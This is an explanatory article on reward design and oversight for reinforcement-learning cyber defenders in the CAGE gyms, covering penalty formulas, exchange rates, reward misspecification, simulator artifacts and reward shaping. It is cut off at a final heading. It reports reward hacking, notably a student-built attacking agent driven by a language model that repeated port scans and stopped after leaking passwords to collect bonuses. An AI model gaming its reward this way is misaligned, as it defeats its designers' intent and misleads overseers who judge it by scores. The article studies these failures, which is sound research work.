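# Reward specification and human oversight for autonomous cyber-defense agents

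## What are learned cyber defenders, and where are they trained?

A learned cyber defender is a program that watches a computer network and decides how to respond to an intruder, for example by wiping an infected machine or setting up a fake service as a trap. It learns how to respond through reinforcement learning, rather than following rules written by an engineer. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts toward the actions that bring higher numbers. Almost all research in this field, known as autonomous cyber defense, takes place in cyber gyms, simulated networks where an agent can repeat the same defensive scenario many thousands of times.

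The defender is called the blue agent and the attacker the red agent. The red agent is usually a script with a fixed strategy. Some gyms add green agents, which stand in for ordinary users. They do local work and connect to servers, and they fail at both when a machine is down.

### One step of the game

CAGE 2, a public challenge from 2022, is among the most used of these gyms and makes a good running example. It models a small factory's network, with 13 hosts (machines) in three subnets. The first subnet has five user machines. The second has three enterprise servers and the machine the defender works from. The third has three operational hosts and the operational server that keeps the factory running. Firewalls separate the subnets, so an attacker has to go from the user machines through the enterprise servers to reach the operational server. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*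 (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) explains that the attacker starts every game with root access (full administrative control) on one user machine, and that the defender cannot remove it from that machine.

The defender receives 52 bits, four for each of the 13 hosts, which encode signs of activity and compromise on that host. It then picks one of 145 actions. *Sleep*, which does nothing, and *Monitor*, which looks over the whole network, need no target. The other 11 commands can each be applied to any host. They are *Analyse*, which inspects one host closely, *Remove*, *Restore*, and eight kinds of decoy. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) gives the total as 2 + 13 × 11 = 145.

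Suppose the defender picks *Remove* on the server. *Remove* clears out an attacker with limited rights but fails against one with root. The attacker has chosen to escalate its rights to root, and CAGE 2 carries out the attacker's move first, so *Remove* fails. Only *Restore*, which resets the host to a clean state and interrupts its service, would now get the attacker out. Before the next step, the simulator returns a new 52-bit observation and a reward, which is negative because the attacker holds root on a server. The highest possible reward at any step is zero, and the next section explains the penalties.

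That number is the reward. An episode is one complete game, which in the CAGE 2 evaluation lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, here a trained neural network that assigns a probability to each of the 145 choices. Training aims for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

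The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 50 steps away counts about 60 percent as much as an immediate one. The challenge calculates its scores by adding up the rewards in each episode without discounting.

The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. It runs the current policy for a batch of steps, compares each action's result with the result expected from that state, and makes the actions that did better than expected more likely. It also limits how much each update can change the policy, so that one lucky batch does not distort it. Training takes many steps. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained each of their CAGE 2 defenders for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes of 100 steps.

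The 52 bits are incomplete evidence about the network, a condition researchers call partial observability. CybORG, the simulator underneath CAGE 2, includes a simulated user whose activity sets off false alarms, according to *Beyond CAGE* (2022). Real software makes the problem worse. For *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) built a test network in which an administrator's scripted health check produces a port scan that looks the same as an intruder's reconnaissance, and a backup job opens a remote login that overlaps with the attacker's in the logs. Their defender sees alert counts, whether each host is up and whether a trap has fired, but never directly sees whether a host is compromised.

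A policy that reacts only to the latest observation is at a disadvantage, because the relevant clue may have arrived ten steps earlier. The standard remedies are to give the policy several recent observations or to use a network with internal memory. Many researchers do neither. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. They found clear failures to deal with partial observability in 20 papers and lesser failures in another 20.

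### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Australian defense scientists developed the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG). All four Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) challenges run on it. TTCP, a defense research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, organizes the challenges. For each one, TTCP publishes a scenario with scripted attackers, and entrants submit defenders for scoring.

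CAGE 1 ran from August 2021 to February 2022 and drew four submissions, according to the TTCP CAGE working group's *Call for Submissions* for the third challenge. CAGE 2 ran from April to July 2022 on the same network but gave both sides more actions, which made a good strategy much harder to find. The working group counted 20 submissions; Kiely and colleagues later counted 18, of which they could evaluate 16. CAGE 3, from September 2022 to February 2023, moved to an ad hoc network of drones with several defenders. CAGE 4 opened in February 2024 and returned to an enterprise network.

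Three scripts play the attacker in CAGE 2. B-line is given information about part of the network in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts with no information about the layout and tries to compromise every host in one subnet before moving to the next. Sleep never attacks, which tests whether a defender can leave a healthy network alone. Each submission played 1,000 episodes against each script at each of three episode lengths, 9,000 in all. The most successful class of entries used a selector to identify the script and hand control to a policy trained against it. This is a sensible way to win CAGE 2, but it depends on the designers having seen the attacker before.

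The original CAGE 2 code had faults that probably influenced what defenders learned. *CybORG++* (2024) lists several: the simulator treated one type of decoy as another, one decoy could not be removed, and the attacker could not exploit certain hosts. The repaired release comes with a faster reimplementation called MiniCAGE, and both Bates and colleagues and McFadden and colleagues ran their experiments on it. Results from "CAGE 2" can therefore come from slightly different versions of the game.

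### How CAGE 4 differs

CAGE 4 is a much bigger game, set on a military base that coordinates drone patrols. The rules that TTCP published divide the base into four networks: a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor's network. Each deployed network has two security zones, each with its own defender. A fifth defender covers all three zones of the headquarters. Nobody defends the contractor's network, where the attacker keeps a permanent foothold. Some of the defenders can send one another 8-bit messages. For each episode, the simulator randomly assigns every zone one to six servers and three to ten user machines, so a policy cannot simply memorize one layout. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that the reason for using several defenders is that a single agent scales poorly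 to a large enterprise network.

Simulated users matter far more than before. Each host has one that does local work or tries to reach a service elsewhere, and the defenders lose points when it fails. About one user action in a hundred sets off a false alert, and occasionally a user opens a phishing email and lets a new attacker in. The mission has three phases, and the penalties and the permitted connections between zones change with the phase.

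In a 500-step episode, *Analyse* and placing a decoy each take two steps, *Remove* takes three and *Restore* takes five. A defender cannot cancel an action once it has begun, so an unnecessary *Restore* keeps the defender from handling a real intrusion, and the machine's user from working, for five steps.

### Why the training happens in simulators

A policy that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes. Before training, it chooses actions more or less at random. Since 13 of the 145 actions in CAGE 2 are *Restores*, it would choose about nine of them in a 100-step episode, mostly for no reason. No company would accept that on machines its staff were using. Training also requires thousands of intrusions on demand, each starting from the same clean network.

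Speed is the other obstacle. Du and Kiekintveld built a test network that runs real software on eight virtual hosts. The defender acts every five seconds, and a 100-step episode takes about eight minutes. At that pace, the 2.5 million steps that Bates and colleagues used in CAGE 2 would take about 145 days. Du and Kiekintveld cut training to three days by having the system learn a model of the network and practice mostly on episodes generated by that model. Their defender is a rare example of one that learned without a separate simulator. The network they describe as operational is emulated, with scripted attackers, generated users, and no production machines.

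*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the main gyms besides CybORG. Yawning Titan, from a British defense research program, reduces a network to a graph of nodes and links so that experiments run quickly. PrimAITE, from the same program, is more detailed and lets designers set the pattern of normal and hostile activity at each node. Cyberwheel pairs a simulator with an emulator and builds the defender's observations from the output of existing detection tools. All of these gyms simplify real networks. A later section covers the resulting difference between simulated and real networks, called the sim-to-real gap.

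### Playbooks and the state of deployment

Many security teams already automate responses with SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which runs playbooks, fixed sequences of steps triggered by particular alerts. A playbook might isolate a laptop whenever an antivirus tool reports ransomware on it. Analysts write playbooks by hand and must revise them as tools change, and *IC-SECURE* (2023) warns that a library of playbooks may be useless against a novel alert.

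SOAR tools also take work to set up. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use*, Bridges, Rice and colleagues (2022) had 24 participants try six commercial products. They found that the tools made people more efficient but possibly made their incident tickets less accurate and complete. Configuring the software for each security team mattered a great deal. The senior participants preferred a balance between automation and help with their own decisions.

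A learned defender could weigh evidence across the whole network and respond to situations for which nobody wrote a playbook, but the security team would no longer have a rule it can read. An analyst can open a playbook and see why it isolated a laptop. With a learned policy, that reason is spread over the weights of a neural network, and the designers wrote down only the reward used to train it.

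So far nobody appears to have made that exchange on a live network. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (November 2026), Rice, Park and Kwasinski wrote that they knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. They audited one benchmark and did not survey security teams, and a company or a military could run such a system without announcing it. Still, the published surveys are consistent with their statement. In *Towards the deployment of realistic autonomous cyber network defence* (2025), Vyas, Bolton and colleagues say they think deployment still requires agents that can explain their actions and keep learning as threats change, as well as more realistic places to train them.

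### Three ways for training to go wrong

The designers write down only the reward, so a lot depends on it and on the simulator that produces it. Three easily confused terms for what can go wrong recur in this literature. The examples here are invented.

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the behavior that earns reward and the behavior the designers want. Suppose a gym that simulates a hospital's network subtracts one point per step for each compromised machine. The designers care far more about the patient-record server than about the screens in the lobby, but the penalty is the same for both. A defender that gives up the server to save two screens therefore scores higher than one that saves the server and loses both screens.

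*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward through behavior that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, if designers give the defender one point each time it removes malware, it could learn to leave open the hole the attacker used, wait for the attacker to return, and remove the malware again for another point every few steps.

A *simulator artifact* is a feature of the simulator that real networks lack. An agent may learn to rely on it. For example, suppose the simulator numbers programs in the order they start, and the attacker's script always starts last. A defender that kills the highest-numbered program would perform very well in training, but on a real machine it would kill whatever program the user had just opened.

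The malware example also involves misspecification, since the designers rewarded removals when they wanted clean machines. The hospital defender makes a reasonable trade-off under a reward with the wrong weights, so it is not gaming anything. A better reward would help in both cases, but not with the numbered programs, where the reward may be sound and the flaw is in the simulated machine.

None of this necessarily shows up in the score. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a defender that can score well but has no practical value, because a misaligned reward leads it to lock every account on the network. They also reviewed 66 papers and judged that researchers had modeled the security task incorrectly in 17 of them. They found minor errors in six more, mostly in how researchers represented the system's state and the way it changes.

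## What does the CAGE reward ask for, and what have defenders done to earn it?

A CAGE 2 defender can only lose points. At every step the simulator counts the machines on which the attacker has root access, checks whether the defender has just restored a machine, and checks whether the attacker has just disrupted the operational server. Each of these carries a penalty. With shorter symbols, the formula that Kiely and colleagues give is

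R = −0.1 (H − 1) − S − B − 10 D

H is the number of non-server hosts on which the attacker has root access, and S is the number of servers on which it does. B is 1 if the defender used *Restore* at that step and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The formula uses H − 1 to avoid penalizing the defender for the attacker's starting machine, which the defender cannot clear.

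Suppose the attacker holds its starting machine, two other user machines and one enterprise server, and the defender restores a different machine in that step. The penalties are 0.2 for the two user machines together, 1 for the server and 1 for the *Restore*, so the reward is −2.2. If the attacker also held the operational server and disrupted it, the reward would be −13.2.

The reward carries no penalty for an attacker with limited rights on a machine until it gets root, or for any defender action except *Restore*. *Remove* is therefore a good choice if the defender uses it before the attacker gets root.

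### The exchange rates

The penalties also set how much of one kind of harm a defender should accept to avoid another. One disruption carries the same penalty as ten *Restores*, ten steps with the attacker on one server, or 100 host-steps, where a host-step is one user machine compromised for one step. A defender that leaves the other four user machines compromised for 25 steps therefore loses ten points, the same as a defender that keeps them clean but suffers one disruption.

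The penalty for *Restore* matters most for everyday decisions. Restoring a compromised user machine incurs a 1-point penalty but avoids a 0.1-point penalty for every step the machine would otherwise have stayed compromised. With n steps left, the gain is 0.1n − 1, which is positive only when n is greater than 10. For a server, the gain is n − 1, which is positive when at least two steps are left.

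Training usually discounts future penalties. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, this changes the answer only slightly, and eleven steps are still enough to justify restoring a user machine. At γ = 0.9, the future penalties avoided by having a clean user machine add up to at most 0.9 points, so restoring it is never worthwhile, however long the game. A designer who chose γ = 0.9 to speed up training would have changed the defender's priorities without changing the reward.

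This calculation leaves out reinfection, which weakens the case for restoring a machine, and spread, which strengthens it. An attacker that already knows a machine can exploit it again and escalate to root in two moves. If it does so at once, the defender has lost a full point to save about 0.2. But an attacker can also use a compromised user machine to reach the enterprise subnet, and from there the operational one. Stopping an intruder that would have reached the operational server can be worth far more than 0.1 points a step. The right choice depends on which attacker the defender faces and how far into the network it has got.

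Near the end of an episode, spread matters less because the attacker has little time left to move further. If a user machine is compromised with eight steps to go and no server is in danger, the highest-scoring response is to leave it alone. The last ten steps are a tenth of the longest CAGE 2 episode but a third of the shortest. A real network keeps running after step 100, and a machine left alone would still be infected. Hicks and colleagues warn that fixed-length episodes bias agents toward short-term gains for this reason, and they recommend open-ended episodes when the real problem is long-running.

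The incentive to neglect late infections follows from the formula and the fixed game length, and it is a clear case of reward misspecification, but evidence that trained defenders have acted on it is lacking. The 52-bit observation contains no clock, so a policy without memory cannot count the remaining steps. Kiely and colleagues found that the most successful entry used a larger share of decoys in short episodes and relied more on finding and removing the attacker in long ones. They suggest that the best strategy may change toward the later stages. The difference could also arise because a defender that sets its decoys first will show a higher share of them in any game that stops early.

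A second, more obvious mismatch is that the defender loses 1 point for using *Restore* on any machine, whether that interrupts one employee's work or the server that runs the factory. Hicks and colleagues use nearly the same example, comparing a user host with an operational server, to show how a reward can treat very different situations as equivalent. In CAGE 2, the defender loses ten points if the attacker stops the operational server but one point for interrupting the same server with a reset, though the harm to the factory might not differ tenfold. This misspecification is also visible in the formula itself, but again nobody appears to have measured how often defenders reset that server when a milder action would have worked.

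### Why the attacker keeps a foothold

The defender cannot clear the first infected computer, although most security teams would try to wipe it. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that this rule prevents trivial defense strategies.

CAGE 2 gives the attacker no other way in. If *Restore* worked on that machine, a defender could use it on the first move, lose one point, and do nothing for the rest of the game, finishing with a score of about −1. The best entries in the challenge averaged between −11 and −17 over 100 steps, depending on the attacker. This one-move strategy would have beaten all of them, but researchers would have learned nothing from it about handling an intruder who moves through a network.

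Calling that strategy reward hacking would be a stretch, because the designers want defenders to evict the intruder. But it would work so well only because of an artifact of the simulator, in which the attacker has a single entrance and never sends another phishing email. The designers blocked the strategy before anyone could use it.

As a side effect of their fix, a defender that learns well should learn to leave the starting machine alone, because restoring it always loses a point and never achieves anything. CAGE 2 makes this easy to learn by giving every machine a fixed place in the observation and the list of actions. A policy moved to a real network would then have been trained to contain an intruder but not to remove it from the point of entry. This is an inference from the rules, and no published experiment seems to have tested it.

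CAGE 4 handles the problem more naturally, because the permanent foothold lies outside the defended zones and phishing emails can let attackers back into zones that defenders have cleaned. Evicting an intruder is therefore possible and worthwhile, but it does not end the game.

### CAGE 4 charges for interrupted work

The simulated user has no direct effect on the score in CAGE 2, but most of the penalties in CAGE 4 come from users. The defenders lose points when a user's local work fails, when a user cannot reach a service or reaches one that the attacker has compromised, and when the attacker carries out its *Impact* action, which stops a service.

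The table gives the points lost per event in each zone and mission phase, as TTCP published them. Each cell lists the penalty for failed local work, then for failed access to a service, then for an attacker's *Impact* or a user's contact with a compromised service.

| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor's network | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
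| Restricted Zone A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational Zone A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted Zone B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational Zone B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |

During phase 2A, the priority mission runs in the first deployed network, and that network's operational zone becomes ten times as valuable. The same happens in the second deployed network during phase 2B. The defenders' observations include the communication policy for the current phase, so they have the information they need to change their behavior when these values change.

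The mission phase changes which failure is penalized more, as well as the size of the penalties. In Restricted Zone A during phase 1, the defender loses three points when a user cannot reach a service and one point for an attacker's *Impact*. In phase 2A those figures are reversed. Blocking traffic to keep an intruder out therefore carries a larger penalty in phase 1 than in phase 2A. In Operational Zone A, failed access to services carries no penalty during phase 2A, because the mission plan disconnects the zone from every other network.

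*Restore* gets a more realistic price here than in CAGE 2, at least in principle. If the machine's user tries to work at every one of the five steps it takes, an unnecessary *Restore* costs five points in Operational Zone A during phase 1 and 50 during phase 2A. The second figure equals five *Impact* actions by the attacker. A defender that restores machines on weak evidence could do as much damage in the critical phase as the intruder it fears. (The tables omit a separate charge for *Restore*, which a later section covers.)

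TTCP describes the second deployed network as low priority during phase 2A and the first as low priority during phase 2B, but the penalties in its tables are not symmetrical. The penalty is one point for an attack in Restricted Zone B while the first network's mission is active, but three points for one in Restricted Zone A while the second network's mission is active. TTCP gives no reason for the difference. The five-point penalty for an attack on the contractor's network in phase 1 is also strange, since no defender is in a position to stop it.

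The larger change from CAGE 2 is that defenders no longer lose points merely because an intruder holds a machine. An intruder who reads files on a host without disrupting anyone draws no penalty until a user accesses a compromised service. TTCP's stated priorities all concern keeping services running, so the reward fits the stated task. The same reward would be badly misspecified for an organization that mainly fears espionage.

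### A reward for the whole mission

The Co-Decyber project, part of a British defense research program, goes further and leaves the state of individual machines out of its reward. It trains several cooperating defenders for a military convoy in which a crewed truck leads and the other trucks follow autonomously. Cyberattacks may interfere with the links between the vehicles. At the end, the defenders earn 5 points for each vehicle that arrives with its cargo on time and 4 for each that arrives with its cargo late. A vehicle that arrives without its cargo earns 2 points, on time or late, and one that never arrives earns nothing.

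Arriving late reduces the reward for a loaded vehicle by one point, while losing one that would have been on time reduces it by five. Two loaded trucks that arrive late earn 8 points together, compared with 5 if one arrives on time and the other is lost, so the defenders should accept the delay to save both. Their actions affect the score only through the delivery, with no penalty for resetting a component and no bonus for removing malware.

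Giving the defenders one result for the whole journey keeps the designers' guesses about good cyber defense out of the reward, but it makes learning harder. The defenders choose among about thirty actions, some of which must come in a particular order. If a truck arrives late, the defenders can't tell from the score which decision was responsible. To address this, the team trained them on recorded experience and started with easier scenarios.

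The trained defenders outperformed defenders acting at random, which is a weak baseline, and the developers described the rewards as still fairly abstract. A mission-level reward can also omit harms that the army would presumably want to prevent. For example, the defenders lose no reward if an attacker copies the convoy's route but lets every truck through on time.

### What the trained defenders did

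The leading CAGE 2 entries earned similar scores with different strategies. Kiely and colleagues compared how often each entry used each type of action. The entry that did best against Meander, the attacker that works through every host in a subnet, relied on *Analyse* and *Remove* to find the intruder and clear it out before it could get root. Two of its closest rivals placed decoys across the network. One of these concentrated on a few types of decoy against B-line, the attacker that heads straight for the operational server, but used a broader mix of types and more *Restores* against Meander.

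All of this fits the reward's penalties. *Restore* is the only defensive action that carries one, so defenders can analyze, remove and set decoys without losing points. Decoys are especially useful because the defender can set one in a single step and the attacker usually wastes at least two steps on it. Almost every entry also scored a perfect zero against the attacker that never attacks, which means it never used *Restore* when nothing was wrong.

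In 2025, researchers examined evaluation episodes from two CAGE 2 submissions event by event, which shows more than the share of each action. The defenders generally cleared an intrusion within one or two steps of the attacker exploiting a host. That speed matters because, until the attacker gets root on the host, the defender can use *Remove*, which deducts no points. After that, it has to either accept an ongoing penalty or use *Restore*, which deducts one point.

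Decoys also mattered because some exploits give the attacker privileged access immediately, leaving the defender no gap in which to act. The researchers found that decoys blocked up to 94 percent of these exploits.

They also found that certain important actions had no effect between 40 and 99 percent of the time. The reward probably explains the defender's wasted actions. It carries no penalty for using *Remove* on a clean machine or placing a decoy where one already exists, so training has little reason to eliminate these actions when there is nothing better to do. On a real machine, unnecessary attempts to kill processes could disrupt somebody's work. The missing penalty is another misspecification, and the evidence is better than for late infections because researchers observed the wasted actions in actual play. The link to the reward is still an interpretation.

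The decoys' success also depends heavily on how the scripts choose their exploits. *CybORG++* lists a fixed ranking of exploits and decoys for every host. On the operational server, the only exploit for a genuine service is ranked 0.1, while a fake file-transfer service is ranked 7. An attacker that prefers higher numbers will attack the decoy. A human intruder has no such list and might well try the genuine service first.

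In the design that won CAGE 2, a neural network decided when and where to place a decoy, and a hand-written rule then picked the most effective type for that host. There is good evidence that this design relied on the ranking, which is a simulator artifact. But people wrote the rule, so the designers fitted the defender to the game, and the network deserves only part of the credit or blame.

### Looking inside a policy

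Foley and colleagues asked whether their CAGE 2 defenders were defending the network or earning reward in some unintended way. They had trained a separate policy against each of the two attacking scripts. To see what each policy depended on, they ran an ablation study, hiding one kind of information at a time and measuring how much worse the policy performed.

The policy trained against Meander scored about −18 on average over 100 steps with all the information. Its average fell to about −45 without the bits that showed which hosts the attacker had been scanning, and to −781 without the bits that showed the attacker's level of access. To lose that much, the average episode must have included something like twenty disruptions or more, because without disruptions the defender loses less than six points a step, even with the attacker on nearly every machine and a *Restore* at every step.

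The policies for B-line also received a bit that showed whether their last action had worked. Hiding it made their average scores two to three times worse, probably because a defender needs to know when an attempt to remove the attacker has failed.

Foley and colleagues then used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a decision by averaging its effect over many combinations of inputs. Information about the attacker's access mattered most for every policy, followed by information about its scanning. They concluded that the defenders had learned the need to remove attackers from hosts.

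That is reasonable evidence that the policy had not learned to score well while ignoring the intruder, since such a policy would not collapse when information about the intruder was hidden. The test is much weaker evidence against misspecified priorities. A defender that abandons user machines in the last ten steps, or resets the operational server too readily, also needs to know where the attacker is, so it would fail in the same way. To catch those habits, researchers would have to look at what the policy does in situations where the reward conflicts with what the designers want.

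### What happened when researchers changed the prices

In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) ran a more direct experiment by changing the penalties. They trained the winning CAGE 2 design 15 times under each new reward and judged every version by the original scoring.

One variant kept the 0.1-point penalty and multiplied the 1-point and 10-point penalties by ten. If the penalty for *Restore* also rose tenfold, as the published mapping implies, restoring a user machine would save more points than it lost only with more than 100 steps left, which never happens in CAGE 2. The average score over 100 steps fell from −17.0 to −42.2 against Meander, which spreads through the user machines, but barely changed against B-line, going from −16.0 to −15.7.

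The experiment is strong evidence that the size of the penalties matters, but only weak evidence about why. Bad exchange rates could explain the poor score in this variant, but not the equally poor score against Meander (−43.7) in another, where the researchers divided every penalty by ten and so left the exchange rates unchanged. In both variants the penalty for a compromised user machine is tiny, either in absolute terms or relative to the other penalties, and the learning algorithm may have struggled to pick it up. Bates and colleagues suggest something similar for the variant with the smaller penalties, where defenders learned slowly against both attackers.

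*Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes a similar case in a different gym, Cyberwheel, where defenders were trained with rewards that a language model helped design. It suggests a low reward value as one reason a defender may deploy fewer decoys and more often do nothing. If this tentative explanation is right, the badly chosen weight would be a form of misspecification. The next section covers the more radical option of removing most of the penalties.

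### Reward hacking is hard to find

Warnings about reward hacking are much more common in this literature than examples of it. Hicks and colleagues explain how a defender could game a misaligned reward, and TTCP reserved the right to remove any CAGE 4 entry that gained an unfair advantage by exploiting a mechanism. Neither describes a trained defender that did this, and it is hard to find a clear case of a learned network defender scoring well through behavior that defeats the reward's purpose.

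In a second set of experiments, Bates and colleagues added a bonus of either 0.1 or 1 point for every step at which the defender would otherwise have received zero. They were concerned that a defender might game the bonus, for example by avoiding scans of machines that could be compromised, but it did not appear to. Under the original reward, defenders given the 0.1-point bonus scored about the same as before against both attackers, while those given the 1-point bonus scored slightly worse against Meander.

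This was a fairly easy test to pass, however, because the formula deducts points for a compromised machine whether or not the defender has noticed it. The defender could not have earned the bonus by ignoring compromised machines. The large bonus did strengthen the incentive to restore them. If a single user machine is the only problem on the network, clearing it now gains 1.1 points a step, so a *Restore* makes up for its penalty almost immediately. Yet the scores hardly changed, so for this design at least, the ten-step rule for restoring user machines was probably not what limited the defender's score.

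Faults in the simulator are better documented. *CybORG++* reports that only some types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty in the original CAGE 2 code, and that the defender's observations sometimes failed to show an intrusion. A defender trained on that code would have had less reason to stop the exploits that went unpunished, though ignoring them would be a mistake on a real network.

Bates and colleagues measured the effect of two other faults, which the organizers fixed in August 2022, after the competition had closed. One made an exploit fail on two of the five user machines. The other made it look as though the attacker had already scanned every host at the start of the game. When Bates and colleagues trained the winning design on the repaired version, it averaged −16.0 against B-line over 100 steps, compared with −13.76 in the competition. Bates and colleagues got the original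 result again when they trained it on the old version.

So the faults, not an accident of training, explain the difference of about 16 percent. But the experiment does not show that the winner had learned to exploit them, because the researchers trained a fresh defender on each version. The old version may have been easier because its attacker could not break into two of its targets. To test whether a defender relied on the faults, researchers would have to train a policy on the old version and run it on the new one without retraining.

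In the same study, curiosity, a technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations it cannot yet predict, did not help defenders in the repaired CAGE 2, although it had helped earlier defenders in CAGE 1. Bates and colleagues suggest that the earlier defenders may have found unorthodox strategies that exploited bugs. If they are right, this would be a real case of a learned defender using a simulator artifact, but they do not identify a strategy or a bug.

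The shortage of examples is only mild reassurance. Most studies report average scores, and a defender that hacked its reward would have an excellent average score. Few researchers have gone through the play step by step, and those who did were looking at a handful of policies in one small game. CAGE 2 may also be hard to hack in the usual way. It pays no bonuses, so there is nothing for a defender to collect over and over, and the best it can do is avoid losses. (A later section describes a game with two objectives, one of which the defenders maximized every time.)

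Rewards with bonuses give an agent more to exploit, as a student project with an attacking agent shows. The project is only a comparison, since its agent was not a defender and used a language model to write real commands against four vulnerable machines. The students first gave the agent a small bonus for every valid command. It ran port scans repeatedly, which collected the bonus but got it no closer to breaking in. The students then cut the bonus and added a penalty for repeated scanning.

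The attacker then learned to stop after leaking passwords, which earned it a one-time bonus. It went on to use the passwords only after the students removed that bonus too, and in one episode it took full control of a machine. The results come from a single training run, but the behavior is clearly reward hacking, and the students found it by reading what the agent did. The final attacker looked worse than the untrained one by average reward, because it had replaced safe scans with break-in attempts that usually failed.

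## Do simpler rewards produce better defenders?

Designers add bonuses like the one the students gave their attacker because an agent that acts at random almost never takes over a machine. If only a takeover earned a reward, the agent would have almost nothing to learn from. Giving smaller rewards for steps that seem to lead toward the goal is known as reward shaping. The risk is that the agent learns to collect the smaller rewards without reaching the goal, as the scanning attacker did.

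Defense has the same problem. A designer who cared only about the factory in CAGE 2 could penalize only disruptions of the operational server. But a disruption comes after a long chain of moves, and the defender would have to work out which of its earlier actions had allowed it. The penalties for compromised machines give feedback much sooner, but they also change which policy scores best, through the exchange rates described in the previous section.

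### Extra rewards that cancel out

There is a way to add guidance without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that designers can safely add any reward of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step and s′ is the state after it. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential Φ, which is usually higher for better states. The discount factor is γ.

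Suppose a clean server has a potential of 0, a compromised one has a potential of −2, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. When the attacker takes the server, the defender receives 0.99 × (−2) − 0 = −1.98. When the defender cleans it on the next step, it receives 0 − (−2) = 2, which is worth 1.98 after one step of discounting. The two rewards cancel, which would not happen with a flat bonus for each cleaned server.

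The same cancellation works over a whole episode. Each potential along the way appears twice with opposite signs, so after T steps the extra rewards add up to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The second term depends only on where the episode started. The first fades to nothing in an endless game. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other added reward can change the best policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the task works. (Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is also safe.)

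*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that when a game has an end, the usual remedy is to set the potential to zero there. Without this step, about 37 percent of the final potential would remain after discounting in a 100-step CAGE 2 episode, and a defender that finished with a compromised server would lose 0.73 points in the example above. A designer worried about neglected late infections might welcome that penalty, but it would change the task.

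The guarantee also covers only which policy is best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that learning speed still depends on the choice of potential.

Choosing a potential is hard in cyber defense because the defender doesn't see the state. If the designer computes the potential from the defender's alerts, the potential falls when the defender inspects a machine and finds an intruder, so the defender loses points for having looked. It gets them back later, but the immediate feedback is wrong. If the designer uses the simulator's hidden state instead, two situations that look identical to the defender would earn different extra rewards, which amounts to noise.

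Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, define the potential over beliefs, the probabilities an agent assigns to the possible states. They tested this on a small grid where an agent checks rocks of unknown quality and plans ahead with a model of the task. CAGE 2 has 13 hosts, each with three possible levels of attacker access (none, user or root), which alone gives about 1.6 million combinations. In 2026, Bates and colleagues still described it as an open question whether anyone can build a suitable potential for a partially observed network.

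### Finding a fair yardstick

Researchers have mostly changed the rewards and observed the results. In the 2023 experiments covered in the previous section, none of the changes Bates and colleagues tested clearly improved the final result against both attackers, although larger penalties sped up learning during the first 10,000 episodes of training against B-line.

The 2023 paper calls the CAGE 2 reward sparse, but the same three researchers used it in 2026 as an example of a dense reward. Both descriptions are defensible because the reward includes penalties for many states and actions, and a good defender still receives zero at many steps.

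The 2023 experiments scored every defender with the original CAGE reward. This is fair if that reward reflects what people want, but it can't show whether the reward itself is the problem, because a defender trained on a different reward is scored on priorities it wasn't trained on. Comparing rewards requires a measure independent of all of them.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, proposed such a measure, and the team refined it for the larger study they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. All three work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Their ground truth score counts compromised machines at two moments in each step and keeps the larger number:

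Score = max(compromised during the step, compromised at the end of the step)

Suppose the attacker holds two machines and takes a third, and the defender cleans the third before the step ends. A reward computed at the end of the step is based on two compromised machines. The ground truth score, where lower is better, is the larger of the counts before and after the cleaning, max(3, 2) = 3.

The difference between a defender's reward and its ground truth score can be large. In one of the team's settings, the attacker moves first and attacks in 90 percent of steps, and its attacks never fail. The best a defender can do is clean up immediately, which gives an average ground truth score of 0.9. Some defenders did this and earned a perfect reward of 100 points over 100 steps, even though the attacker had broken into a machine in nine steps out of ten.

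One weakness of the score is that it counts every machine equally. That makes little difference in a gym where all the machines are alike, but in CAGE 2 a compromised workstation counts as much as the operational server. The score also requires knowledge of every intrusion, so it works only where researchers can see the true state of the network.

### Five rewards in two gyms

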